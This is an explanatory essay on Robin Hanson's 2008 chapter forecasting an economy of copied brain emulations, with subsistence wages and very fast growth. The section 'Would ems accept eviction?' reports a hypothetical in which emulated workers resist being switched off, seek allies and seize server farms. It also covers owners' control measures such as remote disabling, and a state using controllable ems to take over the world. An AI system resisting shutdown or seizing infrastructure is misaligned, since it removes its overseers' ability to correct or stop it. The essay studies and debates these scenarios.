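# Robin Hanson's "The Economics of Brain Emulations" (2008) and its forecast of copied workers, subsistence wages and very fast growth

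## What did Hanson publish in 2008, and where did the idea come from?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published the short book chapter "The Economics of Brain Emulations" in December 2008. It describes an economy in which computers can run working copies of particular human brains cheaply enough for the copies to compete with people for jobs. Hanson forecasts that in such an economy the number of copies would grow very quickly, their wages would fall to roughly the cost of running them, and total output would double far faster than it does today. He had been writing about this kind of economy since 1994, and he later named the copies "ems" and wrote a book about them, *The Age of Em* (2016).

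The chapter appeared in Healey and Rayner's *Unnatural Selection: The Challenges of Engineering Tomorrow's People* (2009), a collection on human enhancement from the London publisher Earthscan. The book grew out of an Oxford conference called "Tomorrow's People", where Hanson spoke in March 2006. Library catalogues date the book to 2009, but a bookseller's entry lists the hardcover's publication date as 16 December 2008. Sources also differ on the chapter's page range, which is 150 to 155 in a bibliographic record of Hanson's *The economics of brain emulations* (2009) and 150 to 158 in Hanson's curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*.

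Hanson wrote the paper to fill a gap between technologists and economists. According to the abstract, technologists can foresee particular devices in some detail, but they judge the effects on society with "amateur intuitions about the social world", so they struggle to tell which technologies will matter most. Economists understand wages and markets, but they regard big technical changes as science fiction and leave them out of their projections. Hanson thought simple mathematical models could do better than either group was doing. His web page *The Economics of Science Fiction* describes the same unfilled niche, which is using professional economics to work out the consequences of the kind of assumption a science fiction writer would explore. He had a background in both technology and social science, with degrees in physics and nine years of research in artificial intelligence and statistics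 at Lockheed and NASA before his doctorate in social science at Caltech.

The abstract gives this purpose but not the argument. The following account of the scenario therefore relies on two other works by Hanson: *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 magazine essay, and *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The chapter's full text was not available to check against them.

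### Porting a brain

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that turns inputs into outputs as the original brain does. According to the IEEE Spectrum account, engineers would make one by scanning a real brain finely enough to record the location and type of every part of every neuron, down to the synapses where one cell passes signals to the next. They would also need a model of how each type of part converts incoming signals into outgoing ones. They would then assemble the models in software, following the scan. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the emulation should behave like the person whose brain was scanned.

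Engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it thinks. In the 1994 essay, where he still called an emulation an "upload", Hanson compared the process to porting software, which means moving a program to a new computer language or a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language a payroll program is written in can port it line by line without knowing any accountancy. Writing a new payroll program from scratch does require that knowledge, and Hanson likened this to ordinary artificial intelligence research, which tries to design a mind. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of the small units. An engineer who had mastered that could produce software that remembers and reasons without understanding memory, reasoning or personality.

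Hanson asked only for a "good enough" model of each unit, meaning that the assembled brain shows the same general behaviour even if it misses some details. He expected early attempts to fail on important details, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He also thought an upload with no connection to the outside world would probably go mad, but that crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for trades like writing novels or doing mathematics.

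The technology requires fast computers, detailed scans, and a model for each type of brain-cell part. Hanson names the same three requirements in his later book, *The Age of Em*, according to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. In June 2008 he expected computers and scanning to become fast and cheap enough within a few decades if trends continued, and the cell models to take longer. He had only modest evidence that the models would come at all. Project Blue Brain, a Swiss collaboration with IBM, had finished mapping and modelling about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses from a rat's cortex in December 2006. A Stockholm team had simulated 8 million neurons in 2004 and seen realistic behaviour. Hanson argued that researchers already had adequate models of some cell parts after little effort, and he saw no reason for the rest to be harder.

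Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, challenged the porting comparison. He argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both. The brain is a natural system, and he saw no reason to think anyone would ever produce a functionally equivalent copy of one. The objection is a strong one, because an emulator can ignore a chip's voltages only if the chip was designed so that programs depend on nothing but its instructions. Neurons weren't designed that way, and some detail of their chemistry may affect what a person does next.

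Hanson argued in 1994 that a good enough model of each small unit of the brain should exist, even if it proves hard to find, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and brain states are stable against small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that exotic quantum effects play an important part in the brain, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. I find Hanson's argument persuasive against the claim that emulation is impossible in principle.

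 It sets no ceiling, though, on how much detail the model would need, and the economics depends on emulation being cheap.

### What "if" covers

A subsistence wage is pay that just covers what a worker needs to keep going. For a person, that means food and shelter. For an emulation in the June 2008 article, it means rent on a tiny body and a few cubic centimetres of space, occasional spare parts, a few watts of power and cooling, and a network connection. An economy is Malthusian, after the English economist Thomas Malthus, when population grows faster than output until wages fall to subsistence.

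Doubling time is how long an economy takes to double its output at a steady growth rate. Hanson put the world's present doubling time at about 15 years, or a little under 5 percent growth a year. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year, making it $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times its starting size.

Hanson argues that these effects will follow if emulation becomes cheap. The 1994 title includes that "if" and a second condition, that uploads arrive before anyone can design a human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. Hanson thought that order plausible because hardware might match the power of a brain well before programmers knew how to use it. He called this his impression from nine years in the field and admitted that many colleagues disagreed. By June 2008 the second condition mattered less to him. Emulation was still his best guess at how machines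 would reach human ability within a century, but his growth forecast required only machines that could do most important mental work as well as people.

The 2008 article gives rough figures for how cheap copies could become. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The last figure is the one that matters for wages, because an employer choosing between a person and a copy does not care what the original scan cost.

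Hanson forecast what would happen if brains could be emulated. Lee's view that nobody will ever emulate a brain is a reason to ignore that scenario, but it isn't evidence about whether wages would fall in it. Hanson took the scenario seriously, and in 1994 he called it "rather likely". In the printed opening of the 2008 article, he expects an upheaval more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this was put "a bit too boldly". His last draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

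### From *Extropy* to Oxford

The idea of uploading predates Hanson. His 1994 essay appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of radical technology, and cites a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle on analysing neural structures at large scale and Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man*. Hanson thanked the roboticist Hans Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, among others, for comments. Hanson added an analysis of the labour market, in which uploads take out loans to buy their hardware and compete for work with their own copies, and wages fall as a result.

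The essay predicts that total wealth will rise but doesn't estimate how fast. The growth forecast came from separate work on the history of economic growth, including two 1998 papers and a 2004 article called "The Next Really Big Enormous Thing". In a mailing-list post headed *Robin Hanson*, Hal Finney (2004) said that an earlier essay of Hanson's had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and asked how the two fitted together. That earlier essay had argued that the world economy takes so long to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer that no single invention seemed likely to push it quickly into very high growth. The 2008 article suggests an answer. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that replaces human labour is unlike any earlier one.

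By March 2006 Hanson was presenting the combined scenario at Oxford. The James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, which Rayner directed, had organised the "Tomorrow's People" conference around one-word questions such as "Longer?", "Stronger?" and "Smarter?", which the book kept as the titles of its parts. Hanson spoke in the "Smarter?" session. *Andy's Notes on the Martin Conference* (Miah, 2006) lists the other speakers as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Danielle Turner, who works on drugs that improve attention and memory. Bostrom's talk also touched on uploading, judging by Miah's fuller notes in *Launch of James Martin Institute, Oxford University (2006, March)* (2009).

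The best contemporary report of the session is "Robots Take Over", in the World Forum on Science and Civilization's *Daily News Brief* (2006). Hanson told the audience that computers would soon be powerful enough to run a model of the brain with the same overall behaviour. The reporter credited Bostrom, not Hanson, with predicting that robots with such brains could take over menial tasks and sharply raise economic growth. The report then quotes, without attribution, a claim that people will accept the "rising tide" of robots because they will own a share of it. Some delegates asked about people who owned no share.

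James Hughes, a bioethicist and critic of the 1994 essay, was in the audience. In Hanson and Hughes (2006), an email debate that began less than two weeks after the conference, he described the talk as another version of the old scenario and recalled Hanson forecasting an economy "doubling every couple of weeks". He also remembered Hanson answering a question about unemployment with the point about everyone owning stock, which suggests that the news brief had printed Hanson's words. Hanson disputed Hughes's account of that question. The doubling figure is easier to believe, because the June 2008 article gives a doubling time of between a week and a month.

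The delegates' question about ownership was typical of the week. Newfield (2006), in *Nano-Punk For Tomorrow's People*, describes speaker after speaker offering a technical solution, and audience members then objecting that the social issues had been left out. Hanson makes a related complaint about technologists in his abstract, but he wanted them to draw on economics, while Newfield, a cultural theorist, wanted more attention to culture and government.

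Two printed versions followed in 2008, the magazine article in June and the chapter in December. Late that year Hanson also debated the future of artificial intelligence online with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and they later turned the debate into a book. The chapter was the least noticed of the three main early statements of the scenario. As of April 2022, Hanson counted 13 citations to it, compared with 78 for the *Extropy* essay and 86 for the IEEE Spectrum article.

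## Why would copied workers multiply and wages fall to subsistence?

A skilled worker takes twenty years or more to raise and train. If an emulation, or em, already knows the job, a copy of it can start work as soon as someone provides a computer to run the copy. Hanson concluded in 1994 that the number of ems could grow as fast as factories could build their hardware, provided somebody paid the factories.

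Human populations can grow only as fast as people can have babies. Wealth per person has risen for the last few centuries, and Hanson expected economic growth soon to outpace even that maximum rate. Copying would remove the limit, and the size of the workforce would then depend on who wanted to make copies and who would lend them the money.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy would have to start without them. Hanson supposes that she would agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. The copy's wages, plus interest on any savings she gave it, would therefore have to cover some minimum standard of living.

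The copy could even start out in debt. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, a lender can pay for the hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so copying stops only when the extra lawyers have pushed the expected wage down to her minimum.

Wages would fall almost as far even if most ems refused to make low-paid copies. Suppose there are a hundred em lawyers, of whom 98 won't make a copy that earns less than $100,000 a year and two will accept $5,000. Those two can supply as many lawyers as clients want to hire, so pay falls towards $5,000 and the other 98 must match it or leave the trade. An ordinary worker willing to accept very low pay can fill only one job, but in Hanson's market that worker could be copied to fill all of them. There would be more contract lawyers than before, many of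 the old ones would be out of work, and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of a single em.

My invented case has two willing ems because one alone could limit the number of her copies and charge just under $100,000. Hanson explains in a footnote that by "a few" willing ems he means enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high.

Wages would fall in other trades too. If a job paid more than enough to cover an em's minimum and the cost of learning the job, lenders could fund copies to learn it. Hanson expected this to take time, because people learn most of a job by working alongside others, and early ems would lack good bodies. He thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers' jobs.

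### What a job would pay

Hanson later gave a rule for where wages would settle, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from the period when he was writing his book. The wage for a type of job falls to the sum of three costs:

$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + r$$

Here $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, $T$ is the cost of training an em for the job, $n$ is the number of trained copies, and $r$ is any extra amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of work.

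As an invented example, suppose hardware costs $2,000 a year, training costs $1 million, the investor must recover that million within one year, and $r$ is zero.

| Trained copies | Training cost per copy | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,002,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $2,001 |

If two rival investors each train an em and split a thousand jobs equally, each must recover $1 million from only 500 copies, so the wage has to be $4,000. With a million jobs, the second round of training adds only a dollar to the wage. Competition is therefore cheap to sustain in common jobs but expensive in rare ones, where a single supplier might keep the market to itself.

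Higher demand for a kind of work would lead to more copies of the workers who do it, but not to a lasting rise in their wages. If clients suddenly wanted twice as many lawyers, pay might rise briefly, but it would fall back as soon as someone made enough copies. Today the shortage could last for years while students went through law school.

The rule gives what the employer pays, but an em without savings would keep very little of it. In the thousand-copy case, $2,000 pays for hardware, power and cooling, and the other $1,000 goes to whoever financed the training.

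"Subsistence" is also a looser term than it sounds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of hardware and utility costs once ems of 1,000 different people were competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds were available. With the invented figures, wages could be as high as $8,000 a year, which would leave an em a comfortable margin but would be far too little for a person to live on in a rich country.

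### Who gets copied

Hanson admitted in 1994 that few people who would make productive ems would agree today to work for subsistence wages. If ems kept typical human values, copying would stop while wages were still fairly high, because hardly any capable em would think another copy worth making.

Hanson expected selection to remove this limit. An em who refuses low wages makes no copies, while one who accepts them may make millions. Each copy starts with the original's attitudes, whereas children inherit their parents' values much less reliably. Lenders would speed this up by seeking capable people who value life even when it is hard, since they are most likely to repay. The typical em could therefore end up willing to work for very little, even if no individual em changed its mind.

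In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) imagined that most ems would be copies of a few hundred people, out of seven billion. The first people scanned might have a lasting advantage, because their ems would have more experience and a record that investors could check. In 1994, Hanson used this as an argument against delaying the technology. If politicians held it back while computers kept getting cheaper, the first few dozen ems could fill almost every kind of job before anyone else had a chance.

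Hanson thought ems who made copies just because they liked the idea would grow numerous for a while, then lose out to those who invested more carefully. He expected ems to give up spending that didn't help their long-term productivity, though they could still have some leisure.

Attitudes to death would also affect labor costs. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour worked as an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. An em who sees ending as similar to forgetting a drunken party could therefore work for lower wages than one who sees it as dying.

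I think it's plausible that a few hundred such people exist among billions, but it's less clear that they would stay willing. Someone who agrees in advance to a hard life may feel differently after ten years of it, and lenders would need a way to find this out before paying for a million copies.

### Em wages, human wages and total wealth

Low pay for ems doesn't determine what happens to human pay. The IEEE Spectrum article compares the economy's tasks to a landscape with a rising sea. People do the tasks on high ground, such as gourmet cooking, and machines do the tasks under water. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises. Machines then replace people at the newly flooded tasks, which pushes human wages down. But they also push wages up for people still on dry land, whose work becomes more valuable when machines do their share of the job better. In the 1920s, mass-produced cars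 lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and car designers.

So far the second effect has usually been larger. Hanson worried that a great many jobs might all need roughly human ability. Ems would have roughly human ability at most tasks, so a small fall in their cost could let them take all of those jobs at once. Some jobs might remain for humans, because rich people might still want human servants and entertainers, and pay for those jobs could rise. If ems could do every job more cheaply than humans, most people couldn't live on their wages.

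Hanson was less cautious elsewhere. In 1994 he thought wages would probably fall for ordinary humans as well as for ems, and by 2012 he was calling the fall in human wages "a very robust prediction". The later view follows from the wage rule for any job that an em can do equally well. A human accountant can't charge $60,000 for work that an em does for $3,000. In 2008 Hanson was more careful about jobs where customers care who does the work, but there may be few of them.

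Total wealth would still rise. If output grew a hundredfold while the number of workers grew ten-thousandfold, output per worker would fall by 99 percent, but anyone who owned a fixed share of the economy would be a hundred times richer. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, summed up Hanson's view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that population growth makes people richer.

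Caplan's slogan leaves out people who own nothing except their ability to work. Hanson wanted them to prepare by trading part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, if financial firms would offer such a deal. He told io9 that those without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans". In 1994 he claimed that an em economy could make almost everyone better off, but the wage argument gives no reason to expect that it would.

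### Hughes and the case for regulation

The bioethicist Hughes called the 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). In the 2006 email debate published as Hanson and Hughes, he argued for a basic income and for strong regulation to slow the transition. He also suggested labour laws for ems, such as reserving 30 percent of their computing time for their own use. He thought governments could fairly limit copying, because people who don't exist yet have no right to be created.

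Hanson replied that he had been forecasting. He said economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is simplest, then compare policies against it. That is a fair description of the method, but he also gives advice in the essay. He tells politicians that taxing ems would be better than banning them, and he encourages researchers to speed up the technology. Hughes had also said that Hanson predicted a small ruling class of successful ems, but that prediction isn't in the essay.

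Hanson and Hughes disagreed less about wages than their tone suggests. Hanson argued that em wages could stay far above the cost of an em only if population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today" stopped most ems from existing. Hughes accepted that regulation would reduce the incentive to make copies, and compared such regulation to the laws that send children to school instead of to work.

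Hanson then gave an example of how hard it would be to enforce a minimum wage for ems. Suppose an em costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100. If an em called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees, paying them legally would cost him $1 million a year. He could instead run 10,000 hidden copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies probably wouldn't report him. To stop him, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an em efficiently, and every other country would have to do the same. Hanson said this would take global governance, and Hughes agreed on this point.

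Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising em wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes thought better technology would make surveillance cheaper, and he may be right, since a government could employ ems as inspectors. The John Smith example also depends on the legal wage being a hundred times the cost of running an em. Smith would have much less reason to cheat if the minimum wage were only double that cost.

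Hanson kept asking who would count as the "deserving poor" in any redistribution. A million copies of a popular em would be rich if counted as one family, even though each copy would be poor. Humans would have much higher incomes than ems, but also much higher living costs. The poorest might be the ems that regulation had prevented from existing. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", but he admitted that counting copies was a serious problem and wondered about a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

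If every em received a basic income, each new copy would bring in another payment, so the policy would pay for more copying. A basic income only for biological humans avoids this and is compatible with everything Hanson says about wages. In 1994 he suggested that governments could tax ems and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out, although he pointed out that if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

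### Would ems accept eviction?

Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate on Hanson's blog, asked what would happen when an em's skills went out of date. In his example, given in Hanson and Yudkowsky, a Google server farm runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. A new programming language replaces the one she knows, and copies of another em, Bob, will do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google is about to switch them off. Shulman doubted that they would accept this without resistance. They could look for allies among all the other ems who expected to be switched off soon.

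Hanson replied the next day in a post called "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He argued that people with ordinary personalities living in poor societies have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of old people who could no longer work. He also listed ways to prevent a revolt. Owners could fit hardware that lets them disable an em remotely, physically separate copies that would become obsolete together, or train each family of copies in several skills so that it never lost all its work at once. They could also offer retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. He didn't know which method would work best, but he was willing to bet that something would work.

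The historical cases are weaker evidence than Hanson needs, because most of the victims were scattered, uneducated or outnumbered, while the Alices would be highly skilled, able to trust one another, and part of a large majority. Shulman agreed that Hanson's methods might work, but argued that if owners could control ems well enough to evict millions at a time, a government could use the same control to build an obedient workforce and take over the world. Hanson thought this far-fetched, since lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether applicants have a peaceful work history.

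A revolt by ems would be a bigger threat to human owners than to the forecast of low em wages. Ems who seized the server farms could still copy themselves, and unless they agreed on limits, their numbers would grow until pay fell again. Humans who relied on their investments would lose them. Hanson answered in 2012 that workers today could kill retired people and take their savings, but don't, because an attack on one group's property would endanger everyone else's. Shulman had already pointed out in 2008 that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved killing and robbing an unusually prosperous minority.

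### Copies acting as one

Ems who did agree on limits would be a bigger problem for the wage argument. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related ems who were each willing to be deleted for the good of the group. Such a group could save an em at its most alert, run a copy for a short task, then delete that copy and start again from the saved version. Shulman thought this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks shorter than an hour. Frequent resets would also stop the copies' values from drifting apart.

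A group like this could choose to make fewer copies and charge more for each. Hanson had written in 1994 that some families of copies might decide centrally how many to make. But limiting copies keeps prices up only while no rival can do the job. Shulman expected that under perfect competition wages would still fall to the cost of hardware and bandwidth, and that the more productive groups would outbid everyone else for computers. He thought the groups might eventually escape this by forming a "singleton", a single authority able to control competition worldwide.

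Hanson replied in an October 2011 post on his blog, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that shared values are expensive to maintain, and that both animals and human organisations maintain them much better in small groups than in large ones. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and resetting them all to one saved version loses what they learned. He thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply, especially because an em could agree before being copied that the copy would end when it could no longer cover its costs. He accepted that copies of one trained em would find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

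Hanson's reply is convincing for ordinary businesses, where a group that loses touch with its customers will lose them to a rival, but less so for governments. Shulman suggested in 2008 that a country controlling much of the world's computing hardware might develop ems in secret and scan only loyal people. It could then decide how many copies anyone made and set wages as it liked.

The forecast of subsistence wages therefore depends heavily on nobody having that much control. Free copying only has to be legal in a few places, provided they have enough hardware to supply everyone else's customers and at least two rival suppliers for each common job. Those places could undercut the rest, and Hanson told io9 that they "would soon dominate the world". He assumed light regulation partly because it is easier to analyse, and he accepts in *The Age of Em* that strong global limits on copying could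 prevent the outcome, though they would require surveillance that would be hard to manage.

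## Why would the economy double in weeks or months?

Copying would let the workforce grow very quickly, but that alone doesn't determine how fast total output would grow. In June 2008 Hanson gave two arguments that the economy would double in weeks or months. One extrapolates from the history of economic growth, and would apply even if nobody emulated a brain. The other is about what would change once factories could make workers. The estimate of weeks comes mainly from the historical argument. In Hanson's formal model of an economy with machine workers, the main example had a doubling time of about 18 months.

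### Three eras and two jumps

The IEEE Spectrum article divides the human past into three growth modes, which are long eras of roughly steady growth. The number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and industrial output about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If another jump of that size followed, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month".

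Doubling every month would multiply output by 4,096 in a year. Kling (2008), an economist who discussed the article online, confirmed to a puzzled reader that this means twice as much stuff every month. He added that growth over the previous 50 years was ridiculously fast by the standards of 1500.

However, the printed range doesn't follow from the printed figures. If the doubling time starts at 15 years, jumps of the same size reduce it to between about three weeks and three months.

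| Jump | Size | New doubling time, starting from 15 years | Starting from 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 250-fold | 22 days | 9 days |
| Farming to industry | 60-fold | 91 days | 38 days |

The last column probably explains the discrepancy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted several formulas to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred formula lets one era blend gradually into the next. In that fit, the industrial era's own doubling time is 6.3 years, and world output has been doubling every 15 years only because the change from farming isn't finished. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives roughly a week to a month.

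The date in the 2008 article also supports this explanation. Hanson counted 10 doublings so far in the industrial era and 16 in an earlier era of growing animal brains, so he expected the next jump by around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098. The preferred fit, in which growth is still speeding up, gives 2072, which is closer to his date.

But a 6.3-year doubling time is inconsistent with a 60-fold jump. If the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, the jump from farming was about 145-fold, and the next doubling time should be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, as Hanson calculated in the May 2000 revision of his 1998 paper. His 2004 essay, which Finney reposted, also gives a short range, 7 to 16 days. The 2008 range seems to combine the doubling time from one fit with the smaller jump from another.

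### How good is the pattern?

Hanson extrapolates from only two jumps, and the evidence for the older one is thin. For the time before about 10,000 BC, he used two estimates of world population, ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The genetic research behind them found only that steady exponential growth couldn't be ruled out. The economic historian Brad De Long also derived most of the later figures for ancient output from population estimates.

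In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the early eras "pretty poor" and proposed checking his model against archaeology. The model implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, while many researchers believed that human behaviour changed suddenly 50,000 years ago. Hanson welcomed news of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. These finds are evidence against a sudden change, but they would fit almost any theory of gradual change, including theories without growth modes.

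The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Only Hanson's preferred formula gives the "remarkably precise" doubling time of about two weeks. A simple sum of exponential curves fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but gives a doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, the June 1998 mailing-list post that first announced the work, Hanson (1998) gave a similar range of one month to four years.

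The preferred formula has a worse record than the simple sum. Hanson refitted both using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the next century, when output grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the preferred formula predicted 22-fold.

The preferred formula has since overestimated growth. It puts the midpoint of the change to industry in 2020, when the world economy should have been growing at about 5.5 percent a year and speeding up. That rate is the average of the farming rate, which is close to zero, and the full industrial rate of 11 percent. The world economy grew by an estimated 3.4 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). Without the speed-up to doubling every 6.3 years, the calculation again gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months at best.

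Other researchers read the same history differently. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model with no separate eras, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger:

$$g = s\,y^{B}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate, $y$ is world output, $s$ is a constant, and $B$ is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. Roodman added random shocks to this equation and found that, in the median case, output would become infinite in 2047. He didn't take that literally, but he concluded that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output could collapse, or it could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI. In 1960, three researchers had used the same kind of equation to predict that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

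Roodman's model does not predict the industrial revolution well. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820. He discussed this in comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online review of the evidence, and accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, as Hanson believes. He also thought the data were so bad that sophisticated statistics might be no better than informal argument.

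Newer work questions whether the industrial era has a steady doubling time. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that productivity rises by equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent by the time it reaches 200. An earlier version, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), does find rare changes of pace, but it dates them to around 1650, 1830 and 1930, a period that Hanson treats as one transition. This is a serious problem for extrapolating from growth modes, but it matters less for the argument from ems, because they would raise output by adding workers even if productivity rose slowly.

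The earlier jumps in growth are a reason to take another one seriously, but they're poor evidence for how big it would be. The milder draft of the 2008 article, in which Hanson wrote of a possible change "just as dramatic as" the earlier ones, fits the pattern better than the printed opening does.

### When factories make workers

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson gives three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth. Factories could make them in much less time than it takes to raise and educate people, which he thought could "easily double or quadruple growth rates". Their cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. And a faster-growing economy would spend more on computers and use them more, so computers would improve faster.

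Hanson explained the economics more clearly in *Brain emulation economies* (2015). Each era has run short of something that people couldn't make. Foragers ran short of food sources and farmers of good land. An industrial economy can build machines quickly, but it has a limited supply of skilled people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns to capital. An em economy could make both the machines and the emulated workers to run them. Output could then grow as factories produced more of both, until land or raw materials ran short. Hanson thought such an economy might double in a month, a week or even less.

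The speed of growth depends on how long the economy takes to reproduce itself. Suppose that all its buildings, machines and em hardware cost as much as it produces in three years. Even if the owners reinvested everything, this capital stock would take about two years to double. To double every month, the stock would have to cost only about six weeks' output. Computers might become that cheap relative to what they earn, but power stations, mines and chip factories would have to become that cheap too.

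### The formal model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 1998 paper, worked out the effect with a standard growth model. His formula for steady growth can be written as:

$$g = \frac{a + \alpha n + \gamma c}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$$

The economy grows at rate $g$, general technology improves at rate $a$, the human population grows at rate $n$, and computers get cheaper at rate $c$. The other three letters measure how much output depends on human labour ($\alpha$), ordinary capital such as factories ($\beta$), and computers ($\gamma$).

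Hanson set $\alpha$ at 0.25, $\beta$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, that population grows by 1.5 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes $c$ about 0.35. The result is the familiar growth of 4.3 percent a year:

$$\frac{0.010 + 0.004 + 0.007}{0.48} \approx 0.043$$

Once machines can do any human job at a competitive price, the weight on human labour moves to computers. $\alpha$ becomes zero and $\gamma$ becomes 0.27:

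$$\frac{0.010 + 0.094}{0.23} \approx 0.45$$

At 45 percent growth a year, the economy doubles in about 18 months. In the fraction that gives the growth rate, the top is five times larger because the cost of labour now falls with the price of computers, and the bottom is about half as large because the economy can now invest in making workers.

Most of the acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price halved every four years instead of every two, the formula would give 25 percent growth. If their price stopped falling, growth would return to about 4.3 percent, even with unlimited copying.

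That last result seems to contradict the argument about factories making workers because Hanson deliberately built in diminishing returns to all inputs combined. The three weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent. When he raised the weights by a fifth, so that the same doubling raises output by 90 percent, the doubling time fell to less than six months. If doubling every input exactly doubled output, the formula's denominator would be zero and it would give no steady growth rate. Doubling in weeks requires something close to this case, which Hanson says growth theorists often prefer.

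Hanson called his estimates conservative, and they are on returns to scale and technical progress. But the model also assumes that new capital never wears out and is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it. These assumptions matter little when the economy doubles every 16 years, but much more when it is supposed to double in less time than it takes to build a power station.

One variation of the model lets technology improve with experience, so growth speeds up innovation. Hanson chose settings that reproduce today's 16-year doubling time. He then lowered the weight on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, and the doubling time fell to 13 months. At 0.24 there was no steady growth rate. Economists can't measure these weights that accurately, so this version can't predict how fast the economy would grow.

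Hanson also considered jobs that only humans can do, perhaps because customers value being served by a person. If humans kept a fifth of human labour's weight in his formula, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. The slowdown is mild because the formula allows large amounts of machine work to make up for scarce human work. If instead every product needed a fixed amount of human work and machines took over four-fifths of it, output could rise fivefold and would then grow only as fast as the human workforce.

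The history of computing is a reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Bank Underground's *Fish and microchips* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that computing power had risen about a trillionfold since the mid-1950s, while US productivity hadn't doubled. Ems are meant to escape this by doing nearly everything that people do, so the forecast depends heavily on the last few jobs that machines can't do.

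### Who would buy the output?

The software executive Martin Ford read the 1998 paper and objected, in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, that workers are also customers. If most wages collapse, he argued, consumption must collapse too, and businesses won't invest in producing things that nobody can buy. Hanson had suggested that humans could live on income from capital. Ford thought this was circular, because the shares meant to give people money to spend would be valuable only if people already had money to spend. He recalled a news report from the financial crisis about very rich people having gold delivered to their estates, and doubted that such people would start a boom.

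Hanson replied in August 2009, in *Take both econ tech seriously*, that whatever the economy produces is somebody's income, so if a smaller fraction goes to labour, a larger fraction must go to the owners of capital. Producers could make what those owners want. Ford had written that nobody can sell 40 phones to one person, however rich, but Hanson saw no reason why growth should depend on mass-market products. He agreed that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive.

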